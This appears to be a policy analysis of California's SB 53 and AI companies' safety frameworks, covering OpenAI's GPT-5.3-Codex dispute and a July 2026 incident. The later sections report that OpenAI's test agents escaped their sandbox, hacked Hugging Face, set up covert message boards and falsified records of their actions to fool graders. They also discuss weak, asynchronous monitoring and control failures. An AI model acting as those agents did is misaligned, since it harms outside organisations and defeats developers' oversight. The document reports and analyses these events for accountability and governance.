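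| Who can overrule them? | Not stated, but the board and Trust must approve some reports | Unspecified escalation procedures | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is there a record of use? | Risk Reports, which must explain some internal deployments | No regular risk reports | Reasons for deployment, in reports on models | None published |

The companies give their best answers about information, perhaps because their safety staff spend their time on tests and like writing about them. Only Anthropic gives job titles for the people who decide, and it does so in the document that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow.

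### The same sentences in different frameworks

xAI's two sentences on governance are very close to the opening of section 6 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published 33 days earlier. OpenAI writes that its governance practices "ensure implementation of the processes in this Framework", while xAI's are meant to "ensure the implementation of the processes in this FAIF", its abbreviation for its own document. Both go on to mention managing risks throughout a model's life, followed by legal and compliance reviews.

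The statute's item on governance explains part of this. But the statute doesn't mention legal and compliance reviews, so the overlap in the second sentence needs another explanation. xAI may have copied OpenAI, or both may have used the same earlier text or the same lawyers.

The same two sentences describe both OpenAI and xAI, even though xAI has no equivalent of the foundation that controls OpenAI or of the OpenAI board's safety committee. The sentences are boilerplate, because a reader could swap the company names without making either one false.

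xAI also shares wording with Google. Both describe their frameworks as their "current understanding and approach of how severe frontier AI risks may be anticipated". The phrase "approach of how" is odd enough to make coincidence unlikely. Each company also has a sentence about changing its approach as it learns more, and the two are identical except for one word that xAI adds. Google's framework came out ten weeks before xAI's.

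Companies can have good reasons to use the same wording. Google and xAI define the risk from chemical and biological weapons in almost the same words, which makes their tests easier to compare. The same definition of a biological threat can be accurate for every company. METR also released its sample framework into the public domain, so a company that borrows from it is using it as intended. Shared sentences about governance are a problem because companies have different governance structures. An accurate description of who approves a model at xAI should not fit OpenAI.

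### Scores before and after the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect, which provides a baseline for judging whether the required documents improved on the voluntary ones. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the supporting quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

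Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance was 20%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve. For governance the ceiling was 75%, the highest of the four areas in the study, and it was also furthest above the median:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
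| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that nobody has finished developing. That supports the argument that SB 53 could have required more detail about governance without writing immature science into law. Together, the twelve companies had already written down most of what the researchers looked for, but no single company had adopted all of the strongest practices.

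The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar post in detail, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 got 25% each for mentioning a related one. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development, and that it wasn't clear who made the final decision or had a veto.

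These scores measure what companies promise, so a company would score badly if it had an excellent safety officer but a short framework, and well if it described an impressive committee that didn't exist. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that the scoring is subjective.

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise on the frameworks written for SB 53. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. In the December edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI got a D+. By July 2026, Anthropic had risen to B- and Meta to C-, while Google DeepMind had fallen to C and xAI to D.

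If the law had caused a general improvement, all four grades should probably have gone up. But the comparison is rough because the seven panellists in July chose their own weights, and small changes in the average of their grades may mean little. They could also give Anthropic credit for the RSP, which SB 53 doesn't require. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so xAI's grade doesn't reflect the latest version of its framework.

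### What came out by other routes

In autumn 2026 outsiders learned important things about Anthropic's safety decisions that weren't in its required framework. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

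Five days later METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and described the Risk Report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

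At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and rely on it for decisions about models. An outsider who read only the RSP would know this and might assume the report was strong evidence. The review showed that the evidence these two officials relied on was weaker than it looked, which even the best description of the procedure could not have shown.

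A second METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. If the unredacted version had the same fault, the board and the Trust also received an understated account.

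Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since details of how to accelerate AI research could make the risk worse. The redactions also mean that readers must trust METR's account of evidence they can't see, although they know that someone outside the company has seen it.

On 10 November Anthropic also admitted in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it can "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate and AI's contribution to research is plausibly a large part of the reason. The company said its determination was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

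METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't by itself contradict that. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole and uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. But the distinction between observing and expecting could affect whether Anthropic needs an outside review. The RSP requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If only future models are expected to cross it, Anthropic could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet.

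SB 53 wouldn't have forced Anthropic to announce any of this. The statute defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, and faster research isn't harm of that kind. Automated AI research is one of the main thresholds in the RSP, but Anthropic doesn't include it in the list of risks when it describes the FCF. Anthropic might have mentioned it in a quarterly summary to Cal OES, but the public has no right to see those summaries. Investors buying shares in Anthropic received a clearer statement about one of its most important safety thresholds than SB 53 would have required it to give the public.

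## The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) made a weaker claim, that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. The model had met preset marks on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks. In the most realistic of these, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

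By 10 February the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group argued that a High rating for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

### One row in a table

The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In shortened form, the row for High cybersecurity capability reads:

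| Capability | Associated risk | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Attackers could do more damage. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |

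Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. It appears in the table's middle column but not in the right-hand one.

The misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale use inside OpenAI. The public release needed safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI had written a report on those that its Safety Advisory Group found sufficient. If OpenAI broke its framework, it did so through its own use of the model, although most of the publicity was about the launch. In its defence, OpenAI described a monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools. It didn't rely on the fact that the framework doesn't define "large-scale".

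### Two readings

The Midas Project read the right-hand column literally, to mean that a model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said its "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some logic. The safeguards on the right exist to deal with the risks in the middle, and only one of those risks involves a misaligned model. That risk depends on long-range autonomy, so a model that lacks such autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguard.

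The rest of the framework counts against this reading. An appendix lists five ways to show that OpenAI has adequate safeguards against a misaligned model. The first is to use tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act autonomously. High cybersecurity is the only entry in the table that refers to this part of the appendix. If models without long-range autonomy were exempt from the safeguards, OpenAI would have had little reason to list a lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy them.

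If a lack of autonomy is one way to satisfy the rule, OpenAI has to present its evidence in a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group has to judge whether that evidence is good enough. If a lack of autonomy exempts OpenAI from the rule, the company doesn't need to write the report.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The blogger thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier LessWrong post about the 2025 version, summarised the rule the same way the Midas Project later did, but qualified it with "probably". The Midas Project's reading is better, though OpenAI's isn't absurd.

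### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even under OpenAI's own interpretation, the company needed reason to think that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and no settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. The model scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, up from 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to thezvi. OpenAI didn't say what score would have indicated long-range autonomy, so an outsider couldn't tell whether 77.3% was reassuring.

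The best evidence for OpenAI came from outside the company. *Model Evaluation*, by the AI security firm Irregular, describes tests in which the model had to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. It completed none of them. It often found a plausible way in, but then failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next or to adapt when an assumption proved wrong. Reasoning and adapting across stages is close to the ability the framework describes.

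Other results in the system card point the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that it was still finding new results after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found it better at sabotage than any model it had evaluated before. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's case for an exemption was such an argument. However, Apollo used short tasks and instructed the model to commit sabotage, so its results reveal little about long-range autonomy.

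OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was capable of it. thezvi argues that a company that can't rule out a dangerous level of autonomy should assume the model has it. OpenAI gives no reason in the system card for treating the two capabilities differently.

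The exemption mattered because OpenAI's monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it could review the model's actions afterward but couldn't block them in progress. The company wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, although it thought the monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. If the Midas Project was right about the rule, OpenAI needed stronger monitoring, some other proof of safety, or tighter limits on its own use of the model.

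### From an unclear promise to a legal breach

To win a case, the Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework, which was probably OpenAI's legal framework until May, bound the company. OpenAI could still argue that the right-hand column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and a guideline isn't a promise, although the entry begins with the word "Require".

The framework doesn't say who decides what a safeguard rule means, so in practice the chief executive could act on any reading that nobody inside the company successfully challenged. The Safety Advisory Group has the final say on which models the framework covers, but that didn't resolve how to interpret the rule, because nobody disputed that the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex.

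A judge would not have to accept OpenAI's account of what it meant in its framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, though a framework isn't a contract. A company facing a penalty can argue that it had no fair warning of what a rule required, but that argument is harder to make when the company wrote the rule. No court appears to have decided how to read a framework under SB 53.

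A further problem is that OpenAI explained the rule in a note in the system card and left the framework itself unchanged. OpenAI had nothing to amend if the note only explained what the rule had always meant, but if the note changed the rule, OpenAI skipped the statute's 30-day procedure for publishing and justifying changes. The rule covers internal use, yet OpenAI didn't publish the note until release day, so employees and outsiders had only the original wording during any large-scale internal use in January.

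OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by amending its framework in January. Calvin complained that the company had neither admitted departing from the framework nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own framework and change it as needed. Under the law, OpenAI could apparently have dropped the safeguard altogether if it did so openly.

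The good-faith exception would give OpenAI only limited help, because it covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably misread its own rule, the exception might protect its statement to Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance. It would not excuse the missing safeguards, though an honest mistake might lead to a smaller penalty. OpenAI's candour about its monitoring would help it show good faith, since a company trying to mislead the public would be unlikely to volunteer that information.

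### Who settled the meaning

The Preparedness Framework specifies who has the final say over a release, but not who decides what the framework means. The February note refers only to "we" and "our intended meaning". OpenAI didn't say who noticed the ambiguity, who chose between the readings, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about it before the release.

The spokesperson told Nolan that the advisory group had helped confirm that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The system card reports the group's finding on safeguards against misuse, but not a finding on autonomy. The spokesperson described the group's role in assessing the model, but didn't say that the group had approved the new reading of the rule.

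OpenAI's reading also gave its own staff more real authority. Under the Midas Project's reading, a High rating for cybersecurity triggers the safeguards automatically, but under OpenAI's, someone must also judge that the model has long-range autonomy, and there is no robust test or published threshold for that judgment. Whoever makes it can decide whether the safeguards ever apply, and the chief executive appoints the members of the group that confirmed the judgment. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

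Since OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's reasoning, an investigator could ask to see what the group concluded about autonomy, and when.

### What the Attorney General and OpenAI did next

In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

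The state did sue OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by models the company was developing and testing, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. But the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the February accusation. It also says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of external communications. If that is accurate, the Attorney General, the only official who can enforce SB 53, has struggled to get internal records from OpenAI even with subpoenas.

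OpenAI said in February that it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have done so, since it was still linking to the 2025 version in September. Its practice has changed more than the framework's text, as it tested protections against "unauthorized model actions" during the delays to Astra. But the February dispute may have had little to do with the delays, which followed the July attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

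### The price of a specific promise

The dispute gives AI companies more reason to promise little. thezvi, who thinks OpenAI broke the law, points out that enforcement would punish the company for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. OpenAI's lawyers could also conclude that the next system card should leave out any admission about monitoring. thezvi wrote that he wouldn't delay the release by even a day to avoid the fine.

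Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to converge on the weakest ones. She cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for officials to set the standards. The GPT-5.3-Codex case partly supports Ball. OpenAI didn't know how to measure long-range autonomy, so legislators could hardly have specified a test. But they could have required every company to say who resolves an unclear rule, and to publish that person's decision before acting on it.

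OpenAI's switch to a new legal framework in May fits the prediction that binding promises become vaguer, because some of its firmest commitments stayed in the older document. But the law can't have caused the looseness that critics had already found in the older document before it became binding. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53.

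Still, the specific wording let outsiders spot a possible breach within days by comparing two public documents. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate safeguards" in the table, it would have had no ambiguity to explain and less reason to discuss whether its internal monitoring was adequate. The public would probably not have learned that OpenAI was relying on proxy tests to decide which safeguards its own use of the model required, and that information is worth more than a $1 million fine.

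The newer framework also contains checkable promises. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI says in the Frontier Governance Framework that it will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Its system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It could argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, but this time anyone can check the system cards for tiers without first working out what OpenAI meant by autonomy.

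## The July 2026 OpenAI incident that fell outside California's reporting rule

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, said at a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

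### Four kinds of critical safety incident

In AGORA's copy of the statute, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

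OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control category doesn't apply because the attack caused no known injuries. The category for model weights also requires an injury, so it wouldn't cover the theft of the weights of OpenAI's best model if nobody was hurt.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk materialises only if more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The statute counts intangible property, so damage to data or software could contribute to the total. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, reports that the company's models obtained limited private data and a number of credentials. No public estimate of the losses is close to $1 billion.

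That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm.

### Did the models deceive their developer?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the deception category to the incident within weeks of the attack. They thought the incident might meet some parts of the definition but doubted that it met all of them, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

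Better evidence came on 26 August, when two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that at least 20% of the AI agents studied had shown a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. In every case the investigators saw, the intended target was the program the agents thought would mark their work, not a human.

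A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that cheating an automated marker isn't deceiving the developer, and that a marker is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. But the marker acted on OpenAI's behalf, and people who monitor agents rely on records like the ones these agents falsified. The statute also doesn't require the model to have intended to deceive a person.

The exception for evaluations is harder to apply. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the statute "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading has some appeal, since OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. But the exception covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," which in the statute means deceiving the developer to get around its controls, and OpenAI's test was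 designed to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena also note that the test doesn't seem to have been meant to include an attack on a real company.

The exception presumably exists so that developers don't have to report every deception they find when deliberately testing for it. If it also covered tests of hacking skill, developers wouldn't have to report some of the most dangerous deception, because a model in a hacking test may have more freedom to attack than any model the public can use. The exception also can't cover everything that happened, because OpenAI says its models first communicated without permission and reached the internet in May, during training runs.

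The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is probably OpenAI's best defence. Arnold and Llerena think it is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, because the attack did limited damage and came nowhere near killing dozens of people. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its actions potentially more consequential, so greater hacking skill alone can't be enough. But the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

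OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to report the incident, but the question was less clear than Snow made it sound. He also answered 16 days before the public learned about the falsified records. Cal OES doesn't seem to have announced a different view since.

### When the deadline starts

A developer has 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, it would have been hard to work out when the 15 days began.

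OpenAI's August post includes three dates that could count as when it discovered the incident. In late May, an internal team saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy agent activity had caused an outage. On 20 July, it linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own models. If California's 15-day reporting rule had applied, the report would have been due in mid-June, on 20 July or on 4 August, depending on which date counted.

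The choice depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's, which the statute doesn't specify. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. If only senior people can "discover" an incident, a company gets more time to report when warnings are slow to reach them.

A report wouldn't have given the state much information anyway. Cal OES's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include who authorised the activity, who saw warning signs or who could have stopped it. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. Members of the public can submit reports too, but Cal OES doesn't have to review theirs.

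Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it wouldn't have applied to an event outside that definition.

### What the EU's Code asks for

Under Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A single death or serious injury meets this definition, so the Code's threshold is far below the 50 casualties in SB 53's catastrophic category.

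The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm:

| Incident | Time to send the AI Office a first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

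These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI first learned of its models' involvement in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it could have met the Code's deadline by sending the AI Office a report at about the same time.

The Code also requires much more detail than California's form. The company must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, and it should include related near misses its monitoring has detected. It must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. To analyse the root cause of the July attack honestly, the company would have to explain why the warning in May didn't reach the people who needed it.

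It is less certain that the Code applied. The Act's duties cover models that a company has put on the EU market, and Euronews reported in October that it was unclear whether they extend to models that escape from a test. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and OpenAI's duty to tell the AI Office might depend on those agents.

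### How outsiders learned what happened inside OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about decisions inside OpenAI came from sources other than SB 53 reports:

- **Hugging Face** disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. It could describe the attack but knew nothing about OpenAI's decisions.
- **OpenAI's own posts** supplied the most important facts. On 21 July the company admitted that its models were responsible and that it had removed some safeguards for the test. On 26 August it disclosed the May warning and said it had restarted its hacking tests after the July outage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the accompanying technical report ran to 37 pages.
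- **The press** found people willing to talk. Fifteen state attorneys general quoted Reuters' reporting in a letter of 3 August from the Iowa Department of Justice (2026). Earlier tests had turned up cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected, and four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous tests. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed, according to Mission Local.
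- **METR and Redwood Research** explained how the agents behaved and what instructions they had received, but not who had approved the tests.
- **California's attorney general** revealed the scale of the problem. In the November complaint, the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The May warning is the most useful of these facts for working out who really decides. As in the *Challenger* case, it didn't reach the people with the authority to act on it. One OpenAI team had seen forbidden internet access, but the leaders who responded to the July outage didn't have that information. Security staff fixed the flaws they knew about, the hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up another message board.

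OpenAI doesn't identify the team or the leaders. It also doesn't say who approved the restart, whether that person could have refused, or whether the Safety Advisory Group knew about it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on releasing a model. Restarting an internal test is a much smaller decision, and someone well below the chief executive may have made it, but in this case it led to an attack on another company.

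The accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, which led it to discover the link with Hugging Face the next day and then notify the company. In the complaint, the Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By OpenAI's account, its monitoring worked, but about nine days after agents began using Hugging Face credentials. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's decision-makers learned from another company what they should have learned from their own systems.

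### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but the terms of the investigation prevented them from finding out who had made these decisions. On 29 July the two organisations agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did, how they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

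Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company had investigated the incident and planned its response. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the days afterward, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One redaction they noted covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model behind the attack. Those details might have helped readers understand what the company was using the model for.

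The investigators also couldn't run the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and added datasets when they asked. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse much of it. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

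The narrow investigation still had advantages. The researchers specialise in how AI models behave, took no payment from OpenAI, and published their findings within a month of agreeing the terms. They also described the investigation's limits prominently enough that a careful reader wouldn't mistake the report for a verdict on the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures.

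OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that other outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its key findings and suggested improvements. On 26 August OpenAI said it was still reviewing the processes that shaped how it detected and responded to the incident. It doesn't seem to have published the results, so the public still has no independent account of who knew what, and when.

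### Is the reporting rule too narrow?

Cal OES told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report all of their cybersecurity incidents. That limit is sensible, because Cal OES has little use for a report each time an AI company's employee clicks on a malicious link. But a rule could require companies to report when their models break into other organisations without also covering ordinary security problems.

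Newsom's office gave a different defence, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." The statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Cal OES can't widen the definition of a critical safety incident by regulation, so the legislature would have to pass another law to do so.

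Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. He said he and the governor had worked hard to produce a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign", though he didn't consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. The two positions are compatible because Wiener was defending SB 53 as the best law he could get signed.

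Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled the bill, made the bluntest criticism. At the August hearing, she said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell how many Cal OES has received, if any.

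Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Because the law didn't require any of these disclosures, a company that kept quiet about a similar incident would look safer than one that disclosed it.

### Proposals to change it

On 21 August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 in a LinkedIn post. In the post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted better protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

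The quoted proposal would make developers look for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. But monitoring alone wouldn't have solved the problem in May, when someone noticed but the information didn't reach the right people. The proposal doesn't address who must receive an alarm, who has to act on it, or whether the state or the public would hear about it.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. California could reduce this advantage by applying the new duty only to large frontier developers, as it already does with frameworks.

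Arnold and Llerena would replace the current test for reporting. Developers would report events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a security failure, even if nobody was harmed. They point out that the current rule requires a company to establish deception or increased risk before reporting, although the purpose of a report is to find out about such things. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account later, to avoid distracting staff during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to set detailed requirements and to investigate.

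They would ask companies, among other things, how long a breach went undetected and whether anyone had seen similar incidents before. To answer the second question fully, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about the May warning. A further question about who had decided to continue testing and what that person knew would directly address who held real authority.

SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills that became law in 2026, dealt with outside assessors and auditors instead. The state's November recommendations would go much further, but they aren't binding.

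### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general have tried to obtain OpenAI's internal records through more general laws. In their August letter, the fifteen attorneys general asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of how it discovered the intrusion and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of test that led to the attack until it could show it could run such tests responsibly. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). Arámburo and Khanna (2026), in *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, reported that the state was looking for violations of its consumer protection laws.

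Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced a formal investigation in early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broader effort to monitor whether AI companies were complying with state law. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

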